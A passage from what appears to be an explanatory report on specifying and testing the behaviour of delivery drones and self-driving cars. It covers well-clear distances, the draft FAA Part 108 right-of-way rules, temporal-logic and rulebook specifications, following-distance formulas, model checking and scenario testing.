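A US government research panel proposed that small drones stay well clear of crewed aircraft by keeping at least 2,000 ft (610 m) away horizontally or 250 ft (76 m) vertically, according to AOPA's *Safe separation defined*. The standards body ASTM uses the same distances in its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), which a newer edition has since replaced. The 2023 edition covers uncrewed aircraft up to 25 ft (7.6 m) across, some of them much larger than a delivery drone. The distances form a flat disc around the drone, 4,000 ft wide and 500 ft thick, and the drone has lost well clear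 when a crewed aircraft is inside it. A helicopter 1,500 ft away at the same height is inside the disc, but one 300 ft directly overhead is not.

A smaller disc inside the first marks a "near mid-air collision", in which two aircraft come within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. These distances come from a 1969 FAA study group. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) questions their use for two small drones, which may each be no more than a metre wide. Two such drones could safely pass 100 metres apart and still count as having a near mid-air collision.

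ASTM sets a maximum risk ratio for a detect-and-avoid system. This ratio is the probability of a bad outcome with the system divided by the probability without it. A system can meet the limit without keeping every crewed aircraft out of either disc.

| Crewed aircraft encountered | Maximum risk ratio, near mid-air collision | Maximum risk ratio, loss of well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position | 0.18 | 0.40 |
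| Not broadcasting | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If a drone had 100 encounters with aircraft that aren't broadcasting, and every one would end in a near mid-air collision if the drone did nothing, a system that just meets the standard would still allow 30 of those near collisions. These ratios assume the equipment is working. ASTM deals with failures separately, and in low-risk airspace allows the system to stop working up to once in 100 flight hours.

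The legal duty to give way applies to every encounter, but the engineering standard applies to average performance over thousands of encounters. A drone can therefore meet the standard and still behave badly in a particular encounter. It is also uncertain whether the standard's distances are right. *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, by the university research group ASSURE, notes that they rest largely on simulations in which neither aircraft takes avoiding action. Researchers had not yet properly checked whether other pilots would accept a drone passing at such distances, or whether drones' sensors could support them.

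### One encounter, second by second

If a drone flying at 30 metres per second (58 knots) and a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second (97 knots) approach each other head-on at the same height, the gap between them closes at 80 metres per second.

If the helicopter isn't broadcasting its position, the drone has to find it with its own sensors. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Amazon's drone delivery business, reports that sensors can do this reliably only at under a kilometre. The table uses one kilometre as the best case for sensors and compares it with detecting a helicopter's radio signal from 5 km away.

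| Event | Distance apart | Time after detection at 1 km | Time after detection at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone loses well clear | 610 m | 4.9 s | 54.9 s |
| Near mid-air collision | 152 m | 10.6 s | 60.6 s |
| Aircraft meet | 0 m | 12.5 s | 62.5 s |

With only its cameras, the drone has less than five seconds to confirm that the object is an aircraft, estimate its path and get out of the way. To stay well clear by descending, it would have to drop 76 metres in that time, from a height of no more than about 120 metres. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) gives the proposed US speed limit as 87 knots, and at that speed the time falls to about four seconds. Realistically, the drone can't stay well clear in this encounter and can only try not to hit the helicopter.

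Callari and colleagues designed their system for that last resort. Their simulated drone could move at most 30 metres from its planned path, to keep it clear of buildings and other drones' routes. Thirty metres is just short of the 100 ft needed to leave the near-collision disc vertically, so in this example even a perfectly executed dodge counts as a near mid-air collision.

The researchers compared two ways of choosing which direction to dodge. The first is to steer directly away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to pass. The second is to steer at right angles to the plane in which most of the error in that prediction lies. Cameras measure direction much better than distance, so this is roughly the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel. Steering at right angles to it takes the aircraft away from all the likely positions at once.

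In 10,000 simulated encounters, the drone had 980 collisions when it did nothing, 81 when it used the obvious method and 34 when it used the second method. Nine of those 34 happened only because the drone moved. Hot-air balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions, and the second method avoided all but one of these. Without balloons, about 8% of the collisions remained under the second method, instead of 3.5%. When the researchers halved the vertical room for manoeuvre, the obvious method did better than the second. The results aren't comparable with the ASTM limits, because for most aircraft the researchers counted a collision only when the other aircraft came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically.

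A drone may have behaved badly even if it avoids a collision. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) argues that if either aircraft has to manoeuvre to escape an imminent collision, the one that should have given way has already failed to do so. Koopman objected to Waymo's panic stop in Santa Monica for much the same reason. Like a careful driver, a drone should act earlier, but it can do so only if it has detected the helicopter.

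### Who gives way under the proposed US rule

Small drones in the United States must currently give way to all other aircraft. Between crewed aircraft, the more manoeuvrable one usually gives way, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. In August 2025 the FAA proposed different right-of-way rules for drones in Part 108, its draft rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. The draft covers aircraft of up to 1,320 lb (600 kg), far heavier than food-delivery drones.

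In FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice on the same proposal, the agency described the change as giving drone operators "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft". A drone would have to give way only if the crewed aircraft was:

- broadcasting its position, either by ADS-B Out, a radio transmitter that many aircraft already carry, or by an approved alternative ("electronic conspicuity"), which could be cheaper and portable;
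- in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busy airports;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- over a Category 5 area, such as the centre of a major city.

Drones flying close to power lines and other structures, in what the FAA calls shielded areas, would not have to yield even to aircraft that were broadcasting their position. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) both read the draft this way. Crop-spraying aircraft often work in these areas.

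One odd result of the proposal is that a hot-air balloon drifting over farmland without a transmitter would apparently have to give way to a delivery drone, although the balloon can barely steer and the drone can stop in mid-air.

An advisory committee proposed the idea in the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), over the objections of its crewed-aviation members. When the FAA adopted much of it in a draft, more people raised the same objections. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the draft discussed right of way. Many commenters thought rules that changed from one area to the next would confuse pilots, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could give way to drones in practice.

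#### The pilots' case

AOPA's case rests largely on how hard it is for pilots to see small drones. It cited a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled aircraft flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of a pilot spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for drones of the size hobbyists fly. Delivery drones are often bigger, and the draft would make them carry anti-collision lights, so pilots may be somewhat more likely to spot them. But pilots wouldn't see them on a cockpit display, because the drones would not transmit ADS-B signals under the proposal, according to an Experimental Aircraft Association analysis quoted in General Aviation News (2025).

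AOPA added that at least 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system and can't carry ADS-B Out. A battery-powered portable device might suit some of them, but the FAA had not yet settled on a specification. Pilots also can't tell from the cockpit when they have crossed into a different population category, which could change who has the right of way.

The groups that AOPA lists as supporters include pilots who fight fires, spray crops and fly medical missions, as well as balloonists and parachutists. These people spend much of their time at the heights where drones would fly. They wanted drones to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft in all airspace, whether or not it was broadcasting its location. AOPA would allow a few exceptions, such as a drone hovering beside a structure it is inspecting.

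#### The drone operators' case

Some drone operators reply that a drone can't avoid an aircraft it can't detect. AOPA agrees, but concludes that operators should fit better sensors. Commenters told the FAA that such equipment was prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved its safety value. Several thought the only workable protection was to require low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast their position.

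Operators also want an end to case-by-case permission. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, describes the existing system as a patchwork of waivers that limits the size of services and slows innovation. The industry isn't united on the remedy. When the FAA met manufacturers and trade groups in January 2026, some attendees supported compulsory detect and avoid, and some doubted that ADS-B was practical at low altitude.

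The dispute combines two questions that are better kept apart: whether crewed aircraft should broadcast, and who should give way when one doesn't. The worked encounter supports the operators on the first question, since a radio signal increased the warning time from five seconds to nearly a minute. The pilots have the better argument on the second, because a legal duty to give way achieves little if the person who has it can't see the drone. Amazon's simulations also weaken the claim that detecting aircraft that don't broadcast is impractical, at least for a company with Amazon's money, although they show that cameras alone leave a real risk.

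#### Where the rule stood in early December 2026

The FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks, until 11 February 2026. It asked seven questions, all about devices that make crewed aircraft electronically visible, and did not ask whether drones should have priority. The agency had earlier considered requiring ADS-B Out on crewed aircraft below 500 ft, but decided against proposing this because of the cost.

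The FAA missed the 1 February deadline that President Trump set in an executive order, according to the trade site DroneXL. It sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July. The contents were not public, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for the helicopter industry's association. The review was still going on on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Congress had given the FAA until 7 December, and Ryan (2026) reported the next day, in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that it had missed that date too.

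The public therefore doesn't know whether the drones' presumptive right of way has survived. Until a final rule takes effect, small drones still have to give way, and most flights beyond visual line of sight still need individual permission. (How regulators assess the risk of those flights is part of the later discussion of permission.)

### Noise and filming

A delivery service can keep its drones well clear of all other aircraft and still make life unpleasant for the people underneath. People who live near the launch site hear every flight, even if they never place an order. As with a taxi that stops in a cycle lane, the customer benefits while other people bear the harm, though here the harm is more annoyance than danger.

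Residents of Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, organised against Wing's trial drone deliveries in 2018. They complained about the noise, the loss of privacy and the effect on their dogs. The territory's parliament held an inquiry, and Wing developed a quieter drone. The mayor of College Station, Texas, wrote to the FAA in July 2024 to oppose Amazon's plan to increase its drone flights from 200 to 469 a day. Residents near Amazon's site had complained about noise, especially during take-off and landing. Amazon later left the city.

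Complaints like these are good evidence that some neighbours find the noise hard to live with, but they don't reliably show how many do, because people who don't mind the drones rarely write to the mayor to say so.

The FAA has to review the environmental effects of a drone delivery service, including noise, before approving it. *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* is the FAA's public guide to the process. The FAA usually measures noise as the average sound level over 24 hours, counting each flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as 10 decibels louder. The agency treats an increase of at least 1.5 decibels as significant if it leaves a home at an average of 65 decibels or more.

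This measure was designed for airports, and a short calculation shows how poorly it suits drones. For daytime flights that all sound alike, the average level in decibels is:

L = S + 10 log₁₀ N − 49.4

N is the number of flights a day, and S is the sound energy of one flight, expressed as if it had all arrived in one second. The 49.4 term averages that energy over the 86,400 seconds in a day. If S is 70 decibels, a hundred flights a day give an average of about 41 decibels. To reach 65 decibels, about 27,500 drones would have to pass over the same house every day.

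A family could hear a drone every seven minutes for twelve hours a day, and a review using the FAA's measure could still correctly find no significant effect from drone noise. That finding wouldn't address the family's complaint. Limits on the number of passes over any one home, the loudness of each pass and the hours of flying would come closer to what people object to. An operator could also check compliance using flight records and a few microphones.

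It is harder to define when filming is bad behaviour, because the camera that a delivery drone needs for a safe drop may also capture a neighbour sunbathing behind a fence. Whether that is an intrusion depends mostly on what happens to the pictures. A person on the ground can't tell whether software uses them for a few seconds and discards them, or the company keeps them, lets staff look through them or hands them to the police. The FAA regulates flight safety and leaves most privacy questions to state law, so the answer can also vary by state.

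A reasonable test would count it as bad behaviour if a drone records more than its flight requires, or if the recordings are kept longer than necessary or used for something else. Inspection drones need a looser test because they fly in order to record, but they can still avoid pointing their cameras at bedroom windows. Restricting where camera drones may fly is a blunter remedy with its own drawbacks. DroneXL reported that news organisations objected to the Part 108 draft because it would treat newsgathering as aerial surveying, and so keep their longer-range drones out of the dense cities where much of the news happens.

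## Writing rules that a computer can check

Most traffic laws are too imprecise to serve as specifications, because legislators wrote them for people, who fill in the gaps from experience. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to cut in. Learners find out from an instructor what counts as cutting in, but a programmer has to choose a distance, which determines how much room an overtaken cyclist gets.

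### One rule, from law to logic

Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at junctions with a Stop sign and a solid white line across the road. It then instructs them to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic" before moving off. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) translates this and other junction rules into computer logic. Sartor and colleagues note that the Code uses "MUST" in capitals for legal requirements and softer wording for good driving practice. Rule 171 uses "MUST" for stopping but not for waiting for a safe gap. A developer needs to specify both, because Britain's draft principles require self-driving cars to follow the Code as well as the law.

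The rule leaves several words undefined:

- *Stop.* Speed readings from a stationary car flicker around zero, so the rule needs a speed below which the car counts as stopped, and a time for which it must stay there.
- *Behind the line.* A car that stops 15 metres back is behind the line, but its sensors may not be able to see along the crossing road.
- *Safe gap.* The gap could be a distance or a time, and a slow car needs a longer one.
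- *Traffic.* A cyclist on the crossing road is traffic. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb may not be.
- *Move off.* Drivers often edge forward to see past a parked van.

An exact version in prose might read as follows, with numbers only for illustration. When the car's front bumper is within 30 metres of the stop line, the bumper must not cross the line until two conditions hold. The car must have stood still (below 0.1 metres per second) for one second within 2 metres of the line, and no vehicle or cycle on the crossing road may be close enough to reach the car's path within six seconds at its present speed. Once the bumper crosses the line, the whole car must clear the crossing road within six seconds.

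The last requirement isn't in the Highway Code, but it is needed because a six-second gap is not safe for a car that takes eight seconds to cross.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. To use it, an engineer first names the conditions. Here, *near* means that the bumper is within 30 metres of the line and hasn't crossed it, *enter* means that the bumper is crossing the line at this moment, *ready* means that the car has completed its stop and a safe gap exists now, and *clear* means that the whole car has left the crossing road. The specification then takes two lines:

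□ (near → (¬enter U ready))

□ (enter → ◇[0,6] clear)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | Always: at every moment from now on |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ¬ | Not |
| U | Until: the left side stays true until the right side becomes true |
| ◇[0,6] | At some moment within the next six seconds |

In words, whenever the car is near the line, it does not enter until it is ready, and whenever it enters, it is clear within six seconds. The second line is a response pattern, the term *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses for a rule that one event must always lead to another.

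The □ at the start of the first line restarts the test at every moment of the approach. Suppose the car stops, a seven-second gap appears, and the car hesitates, pulling out two seconds later when the next vehicle is only five seconds away. The car fails the test, but without the □ it would pass, because a safe gap did appear before it entered.

The "until" causes a different problem. Webster, Cameron and colleagues give the usual definition in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, under which "p until q" also requires q to come true eventually. A car that waited behind the line through an endless stream of traffic would therefore break the rule. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until", often written W, which allows the car to wait for ever. A developer who wants to prevent excessive waiting, which is a form of timidity,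 has to write a separate rule.

A program can check any recorded or simulated journey against these formulas. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation of three roads and two junctions, each car queries the rules before entering a junction. Separate monitoring programs record possible violations, and others then check whether an exception excuses them.

Many traffic rules depend on position as much as on time, and recent research adds space to the notation. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) develops a logic of space and time for road traffic. *MakSafe* (2026) presents a broadly similar framework for specifying road safety rules and checking whether vehicles comply.

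### The following-distance formula

A rule about following distance needs physics as well as logic because, unlike a stop line, the car in front moves and may brake. The best-known attempt to write such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Three researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take "reasonable care". They built it from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The fourth rule is at issue in the Santa Monica collision.

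For the first rule, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, might even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

- d is the safe distance between the two cars, in metres.
- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car in front, in metres per second.
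- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time of the car behind, in seconds.
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate while responding.
- b is the least that it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most that the car in front might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the fourth, which is subtracted, is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets d to zero.

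For example, two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a possible acceleration of 3 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at no more than 8 m/s², the safe distance is 6.9 + 0.4 + 29.6 − 12.1, or about 25 metres. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 19.7 and the safe distance to about 15 metres.

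UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, has its own table of minimum gaps. Its minimum gap for 50 km/h lies between the two RSS results.

| Rule | Gap at 50 km/h | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15 m | 1.1 s |
| UN Regulation 157 | 20.8 m | 1.5 s |
| RSS, rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | 25 m | 1.8 s |
| RSS, as above, but the front car could stop instantly | 37 m | 2.7 s |

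The 10-metre difference between the first and third rows comes entirely from an assumption about brakes. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, a lane would carry about 1,700 cars an hour with a 25-metre gap and nearly 2,600 with a 15-metre gap. But if a car's gap is calculated for braking at 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, the car would hit the stationary car ahead at about 32 km/h in the worst case. Choosing the assumed braking rate therefore means choosing how much risk to accept in return for more traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this and argued that regulators should set the values.

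They also proved that, if the assumptions hold, a car that starts at a safe distance and always follows the rule never hits the car in front. When the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked version of the proof for movement along the road.

The proof doesn't show that the assumptions are right. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that allowing for the worst combinations of vehicle, road shape and weather may force a car to drive much more cautiously, and that in some situations no distance guarantees safety. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* (Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues, 2022) found that the formula itself fails when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. If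 we swap the braking figures in the first example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop in a shorter distance. But if the cars were touching, the rear car would run into the front one during its half-second response time.

Sogokon and colleagues report criticism that RSS focuses on preventing the automated car from causing an accident, rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. That makes it similar to a standard the British government considered and did not adopt, that of a human driver who causes no at-fault accidents.

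### Ranking rules that conflict

A car overtaking a cyclist may not be able to stay on its side of the centre line and also leave the cyclist enough room. If the rules don't rank these goals, the planning software will still put one first, even though no person decided which it should be.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a driverless car developer. Each rule gives a possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A crude speeding rule would give a score of 1 to any car that exceeded the limit, so if a car had to speed for a moment, the rule would not favour a small excess over a large one. A better rule multiplies the time spent over the limit by the size of the excess.

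A rulebook ranks rules by priority. In a fully ranked rulebook, the software compares two paths on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane, but could swerve across a double line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves, however far it has to cross.

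With a ranking, small gains in comfort and speed can never outweigh an increase in danger, however many there are. They could if all the penalties were simply added together, as they often are in reinforcement learning scores.

The ranking is harder to choose if there is a vehicle in the other lane too. Censi and colleagues fed a test car's planning software false data showing two vehicles appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the software selected a swerve into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked avoiding collisions that were the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the software kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle travelling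 the wrong way.

So ranking blame above impact speed produced a harder collision. A company's lawyers might prefer that ranking, but the people in both vehicles probably wouldn't. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations should set the main priorities for safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving these choices to engineers. Developers could then rank the lesser rules, which a rulebook can leave unranked.

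NuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules at the time. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this kind of ranking with temporal logic, so a car that can't obey every rule breaks the least important ones first. The school bus violations discussed later include a real conflict between two goals.

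### Careful drivers as computer models

Another way to specify good driving is to write a small program that models a careful human driver. Engineers run the program and the ADS in the same simulated emergency and compare the results. The legal standard leaves the method open. Proposed wording for the UN's guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the careful and competent driver as a general comparator and does not presume that any one approach is better.

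UN Regulation 157 contains two such models for motorway emergencies, including "cut-ins", when a car from the next lane moves into a short gap ahead. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains how the models work.

In the first model, the driver does not react to the other car while it stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane. Once the other car leaves that zone, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver then brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide in less than 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

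These numbers determine which crashes count as avoidable. A modelled driver approaching a slower car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second uses 11.5 metres of the gap before braking and about 9.5 metres while braking, so it avoids a collision only if the slower car was at least 21 metres ahead when that car left its zone. Software that responded in 0.3 seconds and braked equally hard would need only about 12.5 metres. If the gap was between those two distances, the model would classify the crash as unpreventable, although the software could have prevented it.

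The second model in the regulation also cannot steer, but it behaves more like a defensive driver. It estimates how serious the threat is and brakes in proportion, gently at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and at up to 6 m/s² for an imminent collision.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. They removed each driver's braking from the record and let the model respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it reacted too strongly to small sideways movements. The researchers concluded that the first model was not competent enough and the second was too careful.

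The test was somewhat biased against the models, because it included only emergencies that the real drivers had escaped. That could explain some of the three crashes, but not why two models of the same ideal driver behaved so differently. A manufacturer could find that the same manoeuvre passed when judged against one model and failed against the other.

Waymo's model represents an attentive driver whose eyes are always on the road. It has no fixed reaction time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that response time rises in a straight line with "ramp-up time", which is roughly how long a conflict takes to become apparent:

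response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds quickly to a child running into the road, because the danger is obvious almost at once, and more slowly to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. Waymo can make the comparison stricter by lowering the intercept, which has much the same effect as choosing a quicker human. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles.

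This model is more realistic than a fixed delay, but Waymo chooses the intercept used to test its own cars. The model also covers only how a driver responds to a conflict someone else started, so it can't settle Koopman's objection in the Santa Monica case. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a newer attempt to explain how people avoid collisions. Four of its seven authors worked for Waymo, so independent tests of this model, like Olleja's, would be valuable too.

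### Checking every decision an aircraft can make

Model checking is more thorough than simulation, which only shows what a program does in the situations someone thought to simulate. An engineer describes a system as a set of states, such as "cruising" or "avoiding another aircraft", and the events that move it from one state to another. A model checker works through every state the system can reach, along every branch, and tests whether a formula holds. If the formula fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

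The drawback is the number of states. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and forty in about a trillion, so engineers have to leave out much of the real system.

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied the method to a simple decision program for an uncrewed aircraft that taxied and used runways, unlike most delivery drones. Britain's Rules of the Air ran to about 15,000 words, many of them imprecise. The researchers chose three clear rules:

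1. Two aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, must each turn right.
2. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
3. An aircraft must not taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

They wrote the first rule as □ (objectIsApproaching → direction = right). The model checker confirmed that the program obeyed all three rules. The first two can conflict if another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome, so the researchers made the second formula apply only when nothing was approaching, which in effect ranks the first rule higher.

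They then built a more advanced version of the program and planted an error that removed this priority, so the aircraft would begin turning right to avoid a collision and then turn left to follow its route. The checker found the error. They also programmed the aircraft to turn left if the approaching aircraft appeared to be turning left, as a sensible pilot would. This broke the literal rule, so they rewrote the formula to take the other aircraft's apparent intention into account.

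The proof covered little beyond the program's decisions. The model left out distances, wind and flight controls, and its sensor unit sent alerts at arbitrary moments. This was enough to check that the program chose a right turn after any alert, but not that a real aircraft would turn in time.

The follow-up by Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 formulas, some drawn from interviews with experts about good flying practice. Several show how easily a translation can lose part of a rule. The new formula for the duty to turn right required that if the program believed another aircraft was on a collision course, it would *eventually* believe that it had switched to emergency avoidance. The formula set no time limit, so a program that switched after ten minutes would satisfy it, even though the drone in the head-on encounter with a helicopter described earlier had less than five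 seconds to stay well clear.

To check a rule about keeping 500 feet (152 metres) away from other aircraft, the researchers had to add positions and speeds. Their first model predicted a closest approach of 1,129 feet, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 feet for the same encounter. The model had assumed that aircraft could change direction instantly. Using a realistic turning rate reduced the prediction to 929 feet, still 109 feet too high.

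The rule held whenever the sensors detected the other aircraft 16,700 to 20,000 feet away (about 5 to 6 km). A delivery drone relying on its own sensors would have much less warning, since Amazon's engineers put the reliable range of such sensors at under a kilometre, so the result is not evidence that such a drone would keep 500 feet away.

Model checking found a fault that simulated flights had missed. The program sometimes failed to delete an old fuel reading, so it could hold two different readings at once and approve a route when the aircraft had too little fuel to fly it. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so the mistake never mattered. After the researchers corrected it, the checker took almost two hours to confirm the single formula involved.

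### Translating laws with language models

Experts have translated most of these rules by hand, which is slow. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do this instead. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, now an old model, to translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic-based programming language.

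In the most successful method, the model first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the traffic scene, including facts implicit in the rule, and finally wrote the code. Human reviewers judged 15 of the 20 translations correct, compared with 12 when the model translated the rules directly with the help of examples.

Some failures concerned logic. All the methods mishandled a rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also tended to turn time-dependent instructions such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent prohibitions, partly because ordinary Prolog has no symbols for "until". It didn't reliably rank conflicting rules. Newer models and a better target language would probably reduce all these errors.

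A better model won't solve the problem of vague words. GPT-4.1 often translated a phrase such as "safe distance" into a condition called *safe_distance*, with no number attached. This is faithful to the law, which doesn't contain a number, but a car can't use it. A more capable model could suggest 15 or 25 metres and give good reasons, but someone with the authority to set the rule would still have to accept the suggestion.

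Some words, such as "reasonable", may be worth leaving without a precise definition. A reasonable speed past a school depends on the hour, the parked cars, the weather and how the children are behaving, and any fixed list will miss something. A developer can set limits for the most common situations and use human examiners to judge the rest. This gives up some certainty, but it avoids treating a car as careful merely because it stayed within the set limits.

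### Learned planners and mistaken sensors

Model checking suits programs made of readable decisions, such as "if an aircraft is approaching, turn right", but a trained network contains no such statements. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys ways of bringing legal rules into systems that may include learned parts. The most practical approach is often to check each action the network proposes, without trying to prove the network itself correct.

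*SanDRA* (2025) applies this idea to a language model that makes driving decisions. To keep those decisions safe, it uses reachability analysis, which calculates every position vehicles could reach over the next few seconds. The same approach could let a learned planner choose when to overtake a cyclist, while a simpler program rejects any path that comes too close to the cyclist.

The simpler program needs a safe fallback for when it rejects every action the network proposes, and this is harder to provide for a drone than for a car. Abeywickrama and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is how to specify what a drone should do in conditions beyond its training, such as unfamiliar gusts between tall buildings.

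All these checks also depend on correct sensor readings, which Sartor and colleagues assume, as do Webster and colleagues in most of their work. In the stop-line example, the first formula applies only when *near* is true. If the cameras miss the line, *near* never becomes true, so the car can drive across the junction without breaking the formula, and its log will contain no violation. Somebody has to compare the log with an independent record to find the mistake, such as a surveyed map of stop lines or a person's review of the video.

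## Testing before release

Engineers can check any journey against a specification, but a tester has to choose the scenarios, the setting in which to run them, the result that counts as a pass, and when to stop. A poor choice in any of these can let a badly behaved vehicle through. Testing is still needed even with formal proof, because a proof covers only the part of the system that engineers have modelled.

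### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario describes a traffic situation, such as "a child crosses from behind a queue of cars", but leaves some quantities unspecified. The tester fills in those quantities to get a test that a computer or a track crew can run. Scenarios come mainly from three sources, each of which is incomplete.

Crash records show which situations lead to injuries. A tester can recreate a reported crash, replace one driver with the ADS and see whether the crash still happens. But the records describe the mistakes of human drivers, so they can miss failures particular to an ADS, such as stopping in a main road after losing contact with a server.

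Driving logs record situations the company's own cars have encountered, including near misses that don't appear in police records. Most of a log is uneventful, so software has to pick out the difficult moments. The log also covers only the streets and seasons in which the cars have driven.

Lists written by experts fill some of the gaps, though they omit situations nobody has thought of. Engineers, driving examiners and fire crews can describe a hose across the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light before any driverless car has encountered either.

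The number of tests grows quickly once the tester varies the quantities. In the example of the child, at least seven quantities matter: the car's speed, the child's speed, the distance at which the child appears, the height of the vehicle hiding the child, the gap between the queuing vehicles, the light and the road's grip. There are also yes-or-no questions, such as whether a second child follows, a car is coming the other way or the sun is shining into the cameras.

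| What the tester varies | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Seven quantities, two values each | 128 |
| Seven quantities, five values each | 78,125 |
| The same, plus three yes-or-no questions | 625,000 |
| Ten values each, plus three yes-or-no questions | 80,000,000 |

This scenario is one of hundreds, and it alone has 625,000 versions. At ten seconds a test, a thousand computers could run them all in under two hours. A track crew that needed ten minutes for each would take nearly 12 years, working day and night.

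Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. With five values for each of the seven quantities, a few dozen well-chosen tests can do that. But the values of any three quantities can combine in 125 ways, and 40 tests cover at most 40 of them. If the car fails only when a short child runs fast from behind a tall vehicle on a wet road, the tester may never see the failure.

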